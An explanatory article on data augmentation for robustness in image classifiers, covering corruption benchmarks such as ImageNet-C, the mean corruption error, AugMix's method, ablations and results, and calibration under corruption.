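# Data augmentation for robustness: AugMix, back-translation and fine-tuning on noise

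## Augmentation, corruptions and attacks: the background

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples, assuming that the correct answers stay the same. A programmer might tilt a photograph by a few degrees, or swap a sentence for a paraphrase, and keep the original label. Developers use it to raise accuracy on ordinary test data. They also use it for robustness, hoping that the model will still answer correctly when inputs are blurred, misspelt or otherwise degraded. Well-known forms include AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image; back-translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back; and fine-tuning on noisy inputs.

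### How a classifier learns, and why its accuracy falls

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed set, usually with a probability for each. Its training data consist of N examples, each with its correct label y. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to every prediction, and the penalty is large when the model h gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty:

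average loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The training objective averages the loss over the training examples only. A low training loss usually carries over to test inputs from the same source, but there is no such assurance for other kinds of inputs. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, give the example of a diagnostic model that learned from one hospital's scans and does worse on scans from another hospital's equipment. The diseases look the same to a doctor, but the pixel statistics differ. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels does not.

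Simulated damage makes the effect easy to measure. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added noise, blur, weather effects and compression artefacts to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and called the result ImageNet-C. In *AUGMIX*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) cite that work as finding that error rose from 22% on ordinary ImageNet test images to 64% on ImageNet-C, a result that later papers often repeat. These figures are for models from about 2019, and current ones do far better.

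The reason noise and blur hurt so much is less settled. One common hypothesis is that networks rely on fine, high-frequency patterns that happen to correlate with a class in the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues probed this by adding wave patterns, one frequency at a time, to small test images. A conventionally trained network tolerated low-frequency waves, but its error exceeded 80% on high-frequency ones. This fits the hypothesis, but it measures only the network's sensitivity to each frequency and doesn't show which patterns the network had learned to use.

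### What augmentation assumes

*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of data augmentation. Let q(x' | x) be a probability distribution over altered versions x' of an example x. For images, x' might be x rotated by a random angle between −15 and 15 degrees. Training draws x' from q and treats (x', y) as another labelled example, with the label y copied from x. The definition requires every x' that q can produce to have the same true label as x.

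An augmented image may no longer match its original label. Hendrycks and colleagues show a photograph of a bird whose colours have been swapped for those of another image. Because plumage distinguishes many species, the new picture may belong to a different class. More often, the object is no longer recognisable or visible. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) mentions a large vertical shift that pushes the object out of the frame. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) similarly observes that image operations almost never turn a plane into a car but often make the image unrecognisable.

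Text is harder to augment safely, because changing one word can change the correct label. Suppose "the actors are fantastic", the example sentence in *Contextual Augmentation* (2018), is labeled "positive". Replacing "actors" with "performances" keeps that label correct, but replacing "fantastic" with "dreadful" makes it false, even though the new sentence is just as natural. A language model that picks substitutes by context alone could make either change, so the paper's method also conditions the model on the label.

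*Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) defines "safety" as the probability that augmentation preserves an example's label. Safer methods do not always train better models. The survey reports that randomly swapping and deleting words helped more than inserting or substituting synonyms, although synonyms preserve the label more reliably. A few wrong labels may be acceptable if the examples are more varied.

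### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). A program applies each type at five severities to ImageNet's validation images, so every image yields 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the program also varies the effect between images, so that no two get the same fog, for example. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types and severities to the test set of CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide four further types, such as speckle noise and spatter, so that researchers can tune their methods without using the test corruptions. Papers that count 19 types include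 these four.

The label assumption matters here as well, since the corrupted test images keep their original labels. Those labels are sometimes doubtful at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes severity 5 from its evaluation because the corruption often hides the object completely.

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each type by the error of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For a corruption type c, with E for error and s for severity:

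CE(c) = [sum over s = 1 to 5 of E(model, s, c)] / [sum over s = 1 to 5 of E(AlexNet, s, c)]

The mCE is the average of CE(c) over all types. With two types and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Corruption type | Model's errors at severities 1 to 5 (%) | Model's sum | AlexNet's sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 300 | 400 | 75% |
| Brightness | 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 | 125 | 250 | 50% |

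The mCE is (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5%. The model's plain average error is only 42.5%, so the mCE is not the share of images that a model gets wrong. Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much an improvement lowers the mCE. Cutting the model's error by ten points at every severity would lower the mCE by 6.25 points for noise and 10 points for brightness. Real AlexNet errors vary slightly more than these invented ones, from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise.

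AlexNet's published errors let us convert an mCE back to a plain error rate on corrupted images. ResNet-50, a common network of the period, had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%, which converts to a plain error of about 61%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a clean error of 11.6% and an mCE of 19.6% for a much larger model, which converts to about 15%.

Two reporting practices make results harder to compare. On CIFAR-10-C, researchers normally report the plain average error without dividing by AlexNet's error. Some newer benchmarks keep the mCE formula but change its inputs. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) computes mCE for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using 49 corruption types and a reference model other than AlexNet, so its percentages are on a different scale from those for ImageNet-C.

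### Four tests under one name

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that "robustness" is an overloaded term. For example, if a developer adds motion blur to the training images of a road-sign classifier, at least four different tests could support the claim that the classifier has become robust.

The easiest test applies motion blur, a corruption used in training, to new photographs. A good score means that the model has learned to handle that corruption, but it may have learned nothing about image damage in general. Early evidence suggests that this is often the case. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work by Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning networks on one type of blur was not enough to make them handle other blurs.

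A test on frost or JPEG compression would use unseen corruptions, types that the developer did not apply in training. ImageNet-C exists for this purpose, and its makers discourage training on its 15 types and ask anyone who does so to state it. The boundary is not entirely sharp, because their rules permit training with uniform noise, which is similar to the Gaussian noise in the test. Whether a corruption is unseen also depends as much on the training set as on the benchmark. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that image sets collected from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so models trained on them have already been exposed to most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

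Data can also change naturally, when unedited images come from a different source, such as another country's roads or a different camera. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. The choice of corruptions may be part of the reason, since some selections predict performance on natural changes much better than others, according to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021). Still, a good score on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that a model will perform well on images from a new camera.

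An adversarial attack differs from all of these because the change depends on the model. The attacker searches, within some size limit, for a change to a given image that makes a specific classifier fail, whereas a corruption such as fog is the same for every classifier.

### Average-case and worst-case error

Corruption benchmarks measure an average over changes, while attacks look for the worst one. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set the two training objectives side by side. In both, δ stands for a change to the input:

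average case: the mean over examples of [the mean over random δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y)]

worst case: the mean over examples of [the largest value over allowed δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y)]

Ordinary augmentation minimises the average-case loss. Adversarial training aims to minimise the worst-case loss by training a model on inputs altered in the most damaging ways a search can find.

Average-case and worst-case error can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images, with 100 possible alterations of each. It is right every time on six images, and fails on each of the other four for two of the 100 alterations. The average-case error is 8 failures in 1,000 trials, or 0.8%. The worst-case error is 40%, because an attacker needs only one damaging alteration per image and can find one for four of the ten. If augmentation repairs one of the two failures on each of those four images, the average-case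 error halves to 0.4%, but the worst-case error stays at 40%.

Worst-case error can never be lower than clean error, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states this formally. Worst-case error is difficult to measure for neural networks because finding the largest loss is a hard optimisation problem, and an attack may fail only because its search was poor. Published error rates under attack are therefore lower bounds on the true worst-case error.

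Robey and colleagues propose a middle course that counts an image as an error only if more than a chosen fraction of its alterations cause a failure. With that fraction set at 5%, all ten images in the example would pass. Whether this is the right standard depends on whether an attacker is searching for the 2% of alterations that still cause a failure.

### Confidence, noisy inputs and wrong labels

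Error rates don't measure a model's confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a calibrated model is correct on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models under 19 corruption types and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy but made the models' probabilities less reliable, for example through overconfidence in wrong answers.

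Noise-aware fine-tuning is a form of data augmentation that further trains an existing model on deliberately noised inputs, paired with the correct outputs. It takes much less compute than training from scratch, but it does not always work. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a related method called stability training, which adds a penalty when the model's predictions on a noisy image differ from its predictions on the clean one. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five epochs (passes through the training set) with uniform noise, at three noise strengths and three penalty weights. Every combination gave a worse mCE than the original network, and the method did not help even on the types of noise in the benchmark.

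"Noise" in machine learning can mean a corrupted input, such as a grainy but correctly labelled photograph of a horse, or a wrong label, such as "dog" on a sharp photograph of a horse. The second kind is called label noise. *AugLoss* (2022) treats the two as separate problems, one in the distribution of the inputs and the other in the relation between inputs and labels. A method that works well with mislabelled training data may not help with grainy test images. Augmentation can itself add label noise to the training set if it damages a copy so badly that the label no longer holds.

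### The share of the gain retained

Even a benchmark of unseen corruptions can flatter a method. Researchers compare augmentations by their scores on the same 15 types, year after year, and the ones that survive may suit those types in particular. A check is to test the same two models, with and without the augmentation, on corruptions from outside the benchmark, and to see how much of the improvement is still there:

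share of the gain retained = (error reduction on the new corruptions) / (error reduction on the original benchmark)

If augmentation lowers error from 30% to 15% on the original benchmark and from 36% to 30% on the new corruptions, the share of the improvement that carries over is 6/15, or 40%. A value near 100% means nearly all of the improvement carries over, zero means none does, and a negative value means augmentation increases error on the new corruptions.

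Both reductions must be in the same unit, so a reduction in mCE cannot be divided by a reduction in plain error rate. The ratio also becomes unstable when the original gain is small. For example, a one-point gain on the benchmark and a two-point gain elsewhere give a share of 200%, which may be due to chance alone.

Clean error should be reported too, as Taori and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the changed one; the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model does better on the changed test, but its accuracy falls 14 points between the tests, while the first model's falls five. In many of the cases they examined, better accuracy on ordinary images was enough to explain an apparent gain in robustness. An augmentation that lowers error by six points everywhere, including on clean images, would retain 100% of its gain without making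 the model any less sensitive to corruption.

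## AugMix on CIFAR and ImageNet

A network trained on one kind of blur may learn to handle only that blur. Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to address this. They wanted training images varied enough that a network could not memorise the alterations, yet close enough to the originals for the labels to stay correct. The method combines a recipe for making altered copies with an extra term in the loss. A programmer can use the recipe without the extra term, which matters when comparing later results.

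### How AugMix makes a copy

AugMix takes its image operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the best combination of operations for a given dataset. Some of them rotate, shear or shift the image. Others posterise it (reduce the number of brightness levels), solarise it (invert the pixels above a threshold), or stretch and even out its range of brightness. To make one copy, the program does the following:

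1. It picks three operations at random and builds a chain from the first one, the first two or all three, with equal probability.
2. It applies the chain to the original image. Operations that can vary in strength, such as rotation, get a random strength each time.
3. It repeats these two steps twice more, always starting from the original, which gives three altered images.
4. It draws three weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, and averages the three images pixel by pixel with those weights.
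5. It draws a number m between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and blends the average with the original.

Written as a formula, the copy is

x_augmix = m × x_orig + (1 − m) × [w₁ × chain₁(x_orig) + w₂ × chain₂(x_orig) + w₃ × chain₃(x_orig)]

Both distributions' parameters default to 1, so every set of weights and every value of m is equally likely. On average, half of the copy comes from the original and a sixth from each chain. If m is 0.6 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 60% of the copy and the three altered images make up 20%, 12% and 8%.

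Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image) from the AutoAugment operations because these might overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur. The 15 test types therefore count as unseen corruptions, but the separation is not perfect, because the remaining operations that stretch and even out brightness also change an image's contrast.

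### Why a blend stays recognisable

In a chain, each operation works on the output of the one before, so damage accumulates. If a shift pushes a bird's head out of the frame, no later operation can bring it back. Hendrycks and colleagues show examples of chains that drift into unrealistic images after a few steps. In a blend the original is still present at strength m, with its edges in their old places. Rearranging the formula shows how much this helps, writing x_aug for the weighted average of the three chains:

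x_augmix − x_orig = (1 − m) × (x_aug − x_orig)

With m = 0.6, every pixel moves only 40% as far from its original value as it would without the blend. Averaging the three chains also limits the change, because the average cannot be further from the original than the most distant chain. Neither step guarantees a small change, because m is below 0.1 in one copy out of ten, which leaves the original barely visible.

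Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, measured how far augmented copies are from their originals. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, 9.9% of AugMix copies lay within a pixel distance of 0.5. The share was 3.8% for RandAugment, which applies random operations without blending, and 0.1% for PixMix, which mixes in fractals and other patterns. Yoo and Yoon argue that nearby copies lead training towards "flat" solutions, parameter settings where a small change barely raises the loss, and that these solutions are more robust. They also expect more nearby copies to bring a larger gain, but PixMix had a lower error than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C (10.6% against 15.2%) despite having far fewer nearby copies.

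### The consistency loss

For each training image the program makes two copies, and the network predicts a label distribution for the original and for both copies. Training then minimises

L(p_orig, y) + λ JS(p_orig; p₁; p₂)

Here L is the ordinary classification loss for the original image with label y, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions differ. To compute it, take their average M = (p_orig + p₁ + p₂) / 3, find the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of each prediction from M, and average the results:

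JS = (1/3) × (KL[p_orig ‖ M] + KL[p₁ ‖ M] + KL[p₂ ‖ M])

KL[p ‖ M] = Σ p(c) × ln(p(c) / M(c)), summed over the classes c

Suppose there are two classes, and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original, (0.7, 0.3) for one copy and (0.5, 0.5) for the other. The average M is (0.7, 0.3).

| Prediction | KL divergence from M | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) | 0.116 |
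| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 ln(0.7/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) | 0.087 |

The three values add up to about 0.203, so their average, the divergence, is 0.068 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). If we pick one of the three predictions at random and draw a class from it, the divergence is the average amount of information the class gives about which prediction it came from. Complete identification would take ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so 0.068 is mild disagreement. Because the divergence can never exceed ln 3, one badly damaged copy cannot make the penalty arbitrarily large, as it could if the penalty were a plain KL divergence between two predictions.

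If the first class is correct, the classification loss for the original is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. With λ set to 10 for illustration, the consistency term adds 0.678 and makes up most of the total, even though none of the predictions favours the wrong class. The classification term is still essential, because a network that produced the same output for every image would have zero divergence but be useless as a classifier.

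The label y appears only in the first term, which uses the unaltered image, so a damaged copy affects training differently than in ordinary augmentation. If a bird's colours were swapped for those of another image, ordinary augmentation would pair the altered picture with a possibly wrong species label. AugMix's loss would push the network to predict the same species for the original and altered pictures, which would teach it to ignore colour even where colour separates the classes. AugMix does not swap colours between images, but solarising and posterising do change them. Blending limits the harm because some of the true colour usually remains.

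The practical effect of such damage is uncertain. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested lowering the confidence of a training label as the alteration became stronger. It used TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random and often high strength. Softer labels helped when training used a single type of operation, but the benefit vanished as more types were added. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, the harshest softening cut accuracy on corrupted images from 31.0% to 26.4%. Either occasional label damage matters little when the operations are varied, or softer labels are the wrong remedy. The study did not test AugMix.

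The consistency loss also slows training, though not later use of the model, because the network must process three images for every training example. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, timed NoisyMix, a successor to AugMix that uses the same three-image loss. One pass through CIFAR-100 took 38 seconds, against 18 for ordinary training, and one through TinyImageNet took 89 seconds, against 33. AugMix should be similar, since *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reports comparable computational demands for training the two methods. The original paper's description of AugMix as adding "limited computational overhead" fits the image mixing better than the loss. Using one augmented copy instead of two would take less computation, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it worked less well, while a third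 copy added very little.

### Results on CIFAR

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four types of network with and without AugMix. Both versions also used the usual random flips and crops.

| Network | Clean error, standard (%) | Clean error, AugMix (%) | CIFAR-10-C error, standard (%) | CIFAR-10-C error, AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 6.1 | 6.5 | 30.8 | 15.0 |
| DenseNet | 5.8 | 4.9 | 30.7 | 12.7 |
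| Wide ResNet | 5.2 | 4.9 | 26.9 | 11.2 |
| ResNeXt | 4.3 | 4.2 | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| Mean | 5.4 | 5.1 | 29.0 | 12.5 |

Mean error on corrupted images fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. (The paper's introduction gives 28.4% and 12.4%, which do not match its table.) Clean error hardly changed, so better accuracy on ordinary images cannot explain the improvement. The gap between clean and corrupted error shrank from 23.6 points to 7.4. On CIFAR-100-C, with the same settings, error fell from 55.6% to 38.3%.

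The other augmentations helped much less than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 23.5% error, and AutoAugment without the overlapping operations reached 26.0%. Cutout and CutMix (which pastes a patch from one image into another) lowered error on clean images, but their error on corrupted images was slightly above the 29.0% of standard training.

The CIFAR result has held up well when other researchers have tested it. Erichson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each method and found a mean CIFAR-10-C error of 26.2% without AugMix and 11.2% with it. The five AugMix runs ranged from 10.7% to 11.9%, so random variation between training runs cannot explain the difference.

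### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs, far larger and more varied than those in CIFAR. Hendrycks and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and compared AugMix with methods others had proposed for images of this size. In the table, "random operations" applies a random selection of AugMix's operations to each image, without the blending or the consistency loss. Patch Uniform adds uniform noise to a random region of each image. Stylized ImageNet adds training images repainted in the style of artworks.

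| Method | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (%) | ImageNet-P flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Random operations | 23.6 | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5 | 74.3 | 45.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AutoAugment, overlaps removed | 22.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. At the time, these were the best ImageNet-C results for a single method with this network. Much larger models such as DINOv3 now do far better.

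Two details of the comparison may make AugMix's gain look larger. The AugMix and AutoAugment models were trained for 180 epochs, twice the usual 90 for a ResNet-50. AugMix also processes three images per example, so its training put six times as many images through the network as a normal run. The baseline was also unusually weak. Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured an mCE of 76.7% for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error of 23.9%, and a 2026 study reports the same mCE for its own ResNet-50. Against that figure, AugMix's advantage would be about 8 points instead of 12. The two baselines must differ in training or in how the test images were processed, but it is unclear which.

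Plain error rates show a similar pattern. Using publicly available models, Erichson and colleagues measured an average error on ImageNet-C of 60.8% for the standard ResNet-50 and 51.7% for the AugMix version. This improvement is substantial but smaller than on CIFAR-10-C, where AugMix more than halved the error. The AugMix model still misclassified about half of the corrupted ImageNet images.

AugMix improved results on all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, by an average of 12 points on the AlexNet-relative scale. The largest gains were on contrast (21 points) and motion blur (18 points), perhaps partly because these corruptions resemble the effects of AugMix's training operations. Some of the operations alter contrast, and averaging an image with shifted copies of itself produces double edges that look a little like motion blur. Resemblance less easily explains the gains of 14 or 15 points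 on the noise types, since AugMix adds no noise. Testing on corruptions chosen to be unlike the training operations would show how much of the gain depends on resemblance.

ImageNet-P measures whether a model's predictions, right or wrong, stay the same across short sequences in which an image gradually changes, for example by getting brighter or rotating. For most types of change, researchers count how often the predicted class differs between neighbouring frames, and for noise they compare every frame with the first. They then divide the result by AlexNet's, so a flip rate of 37.4% means the predicted class changes about 37% as often as AlexNet's, not that it changes in 37% of frames.

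Four of the ten sequence types in ImageNet-P (translation, rotation, tilt and scale) are geometric changes similar to those AugMix uses in training, but they don't account for most of the fall from 57.2% to 37.4%. The flip rate fell by an average of 19 points on these four types and 20 points on the other six, which include noise, blur and snow. The random-operations model was also trained on geometric changes, yet its flip rate on the same four types fell by only about 3 points, so training on such changes was evidently not enough to make its predictions stable.

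A model that is consistently wrong can have a low flip rate, so the flip rate means little without the error rate. Adding Stylized ImageNet to AugMix lowered the mCE further but raised both clean error and the flip rate. On CIFAR-10-P, where researchers report the plain flip probability, AugMix reduced it from 4.3% to 1.6% and also slightly lowered clean error. AugMix also improved calibration on corrupted images.

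Much of AugMix's robustness fades if a developer fine-tunes the model on ordinary images for a new task. Erichson and colleagues fine-tuned the standard and AugMix ImageNet models on CIFAR-10. The AugMix model's advantage on corrupted images fell from 9.1 points on ImageNet-C to 2.8 points after fine-tuning (79.9% accuracy against 77.1%). The fine-tuned AugMix model was also 0.7 points better on clean images, so only about two points of its advantage were specific to corruption.

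### What each part contributes

To separate the ingredients, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different combinations of them.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random chains | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random chains and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixing alone | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixing and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

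Random chains alone reduce CIFAR-10-C error by 9.9 points, 63% of AugMix's total gain of 15.7. Mixing removes another 3.5 to 3.9 points, depending on whether the consistency loss is present, and the consistency loss removes 1.9 to 2.3. The effects of mixing and the loss are roughly additive, so neither seems to depend on the other. Mixing without the loss achieves 88% of the total gain and avoids roughly doubling or tripling the training time.

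The proportions are different on ImageNet, where random operations account for 4.5 of the 12.2 points (37%) by which AugMix lowered the mCE. The remaining 63% must come from mixing, the consistency loss and possibly longer training, but the paper has no equivalent table that separates them. Random chains of operations also did much better than AutoAugment's searched combinations for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C (17.0% error against 23.9%), but worse on ImageNet-C (an mCE of 76.1% against 72.7%).

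When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, CIFAR-10-C error rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggest that blending images of different classes and then altering the result may produce images whose labels no longer fit. AugMix's exact settings seem to matter less, since changing the number of chains, their length or the distribution of the weights made little difference to the mCE on ImageNet-C.

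The ablation doesn't show what the network learns from AugMix, but a wave-pattern test by Hendrycks and colleagues offers a clue. A network trained with Cutout was about as fragile as the standard one, but the AugMix network did much better on medium and high frequencies and no worse on low ones. It had evidently become less sensitive to fine patterns, although none of its training operations added waves or noise.

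NoisyMix helps to check the role of the consistency loss. The method of Erichson and colleagues keeps AugMix's copies and loss, then blends pairs of different images and injects noise, both in the input and in the network's hidden layers. Their ablation used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100-C:

| Added to standard training | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.6 |
| AugMix copies | 36.0 |
| AugMix copies and consistency loss | 33.1 |
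| The same, plus noise | 33.3 |
| The same as AugMix, plus blending of pairs | 30.7 |
| Everything (NoisyMix) | 28.1 |

The copies account for 16.6 points and the consistency loss for 2.9, close to what the AugMix paper found. Adding only noise to AugMix doesn't help, but noise lowers error by 2.6 points when pairs are also blended. The gain from blending pairs seems to conflict with AugMix's failure when added to Mixup. One difference is that NoisyMix blends the original pair and the altered pair in the same proportions, so the consistency loss compares predictions for matching blends.

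Training with noise makes the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C easier, and Erichson and colleagues also report results without them. NoisyMix was 4.0 points more accurate than AugMix across all 15 corruption types and 1.9 points more accurate without the three noise types, so about half of its lead came from corruptions similar to the noise used in its training.

### AugMix as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

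Researchers still include AugMix in comparisons, usually as an established baseline. Results vary considerably, but the simpler TrivialAugment has often outperformed it.

| Source | Network and test | Standard (%) | AugMix (%) | TrivialAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siedel and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C error | 28.5 | 13.4 | 12.9 |
| Siedel and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100-C error | 51.9 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
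| Siedel and colleagues | Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet-C error | 75.3 | 63.9 | 60.4 |
| Yoo and Yoon | ResNet-18, ImageNet-C error | 69.4 | 69.3 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C mCE | 76.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |

TrivialAugment's half-point lead on CIFAR-10-C could easily come from overlap between its training operations and the test corruptions. Its operations include brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, four of the five that AugMix removed to avoid this overlap.

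AugMix still cuts error substantially on small images, but its effect on ImageNet-C in two recent studies is much smaller than in the original paper. In *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), it lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 by only 3.9 points, from 76.7% to 72.8%, and Mixup did better, at 71.7%. AugMix did better than Mixup among the public models that Erichson and colleagues tested, with an ImageNet-C error of 51.7% compared with 53.8%.

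Differences in training probably explain much of this. Yang and colleagues used standard software modules and trained for 90 epochs, half as long as the original. Their description of AugMix lists a strength setting for the image operations but no consistency loss. If they left the loss out, they tested only the image-mixing half of the method. "AugMix" in a results table can therefore refer to two quite different amounts of training.

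Yoo and Yoon found no benefit from AugMix on ImageNet-C, where error was 69.37% without it and 69.34% with it. They used a smaller ResNet-18, trained it for 50 epochs and ran the experiment once. In the same set-up, PixMix reduced error to 61.5%, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through another neural network, reduced it to 56.7%. The short schedule therefore didn't prevent every augmentation from working, though it may have hurt AugMix more than the others. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced their error from 30.5% to 15.2%. Clean error also fell, by about a third as much, because their standard network was weak, with a clean error of 9.8%.

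The consistency loss does not always help either. Siedel and colleagues added it to a pipeline that already combined TrivialAugment, artificially generated images and artistic restyling. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but fell by 0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on TinyImageNet-C, even though the number of training images tripled. The training set may already have been so varied that an additional penalty for inconsistent predictions constrained the network too much to fit the data.

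Longer and more elaborate training can also match AugMix's original score without AugMix. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs with TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and other techniques. It had an mCE of 66.5% and a clean error of 19.3%, while the 2019 AugMix model had 68.4% and 22.4%.

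## Calibration under corruption

Even with AugMix, a ResNet-50 misclassifies about half of the images in ImageNet-C. These mistakes do less harm if the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, because a person can then check the low-confidence predictions. An augmentation can lower error without improving calibration, or the reverse.

### Measuring calibration

Hendrycks and colleagues sort a model's test predictions by confidence and divide them into bins of 100. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error combines the gaps, with nᵢ for the number of predictions in bin i and n for the total:

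RMS calibration error = √[ Σ (nᵢ / n) × (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)² ]

Suppose there are two bins of equal size:

| Bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The RMS calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01) = √0.025, or about 15.8%.

Many papers instead report the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the sizes of the gaps without squaring them. Here it would be 15%. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never below the ECE for the same bins. Neither measure shows the direction of a gap, so a model gets the same score whether its confidence is 20 points too high or 20 points too low.

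A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes, always with 10% confidence, is useless but perfectly calibrated, because it is right 10% of the time. A classifier that is right on 95% of images but always reports 75% confidence is accurate but badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 20 percentage points.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It equals the squared RMS calibration error plus the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the bins, which in the two-bin example is 0.025 + 0.230 = 0.255. Most of the score comes from the second term, which is large when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly.

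### AugMix and Mixup on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues measured RMS calibration error for the same four types of network on which they had tested accuracy. These are the averages:

| Training | Calibration error, clean (%) | Calibration error, CIFAR-10-C (%) | Classification error, CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Cutout | 4.7 | 22.5 | 30.2 |
| CutMix | 4.2 | 19.6 | 30.3 |
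| AutoAugment, overlaps removed | 4.6 | 17.4 | 26.0 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

AugMix lowered calibration error from 5.7% to 3.6% on clean images and from 23.0% to 8.5% on corrupted ones. Error on corrupted images fell for all four networks. On clean images the improvement was less consistent, and the ResNeXt's error stayed at 3.0%.

Much of the calibration gain on corrupted images could come from better accuracy. A standard network tends to stay confident on corrupted images even as its accuracy drops. AugMix raised accuracy on these images by 16.5 points, which would close most of the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the network's confidence never changed. The averages do not show how much AugMix also reduced the networks' confidence on difficult images.

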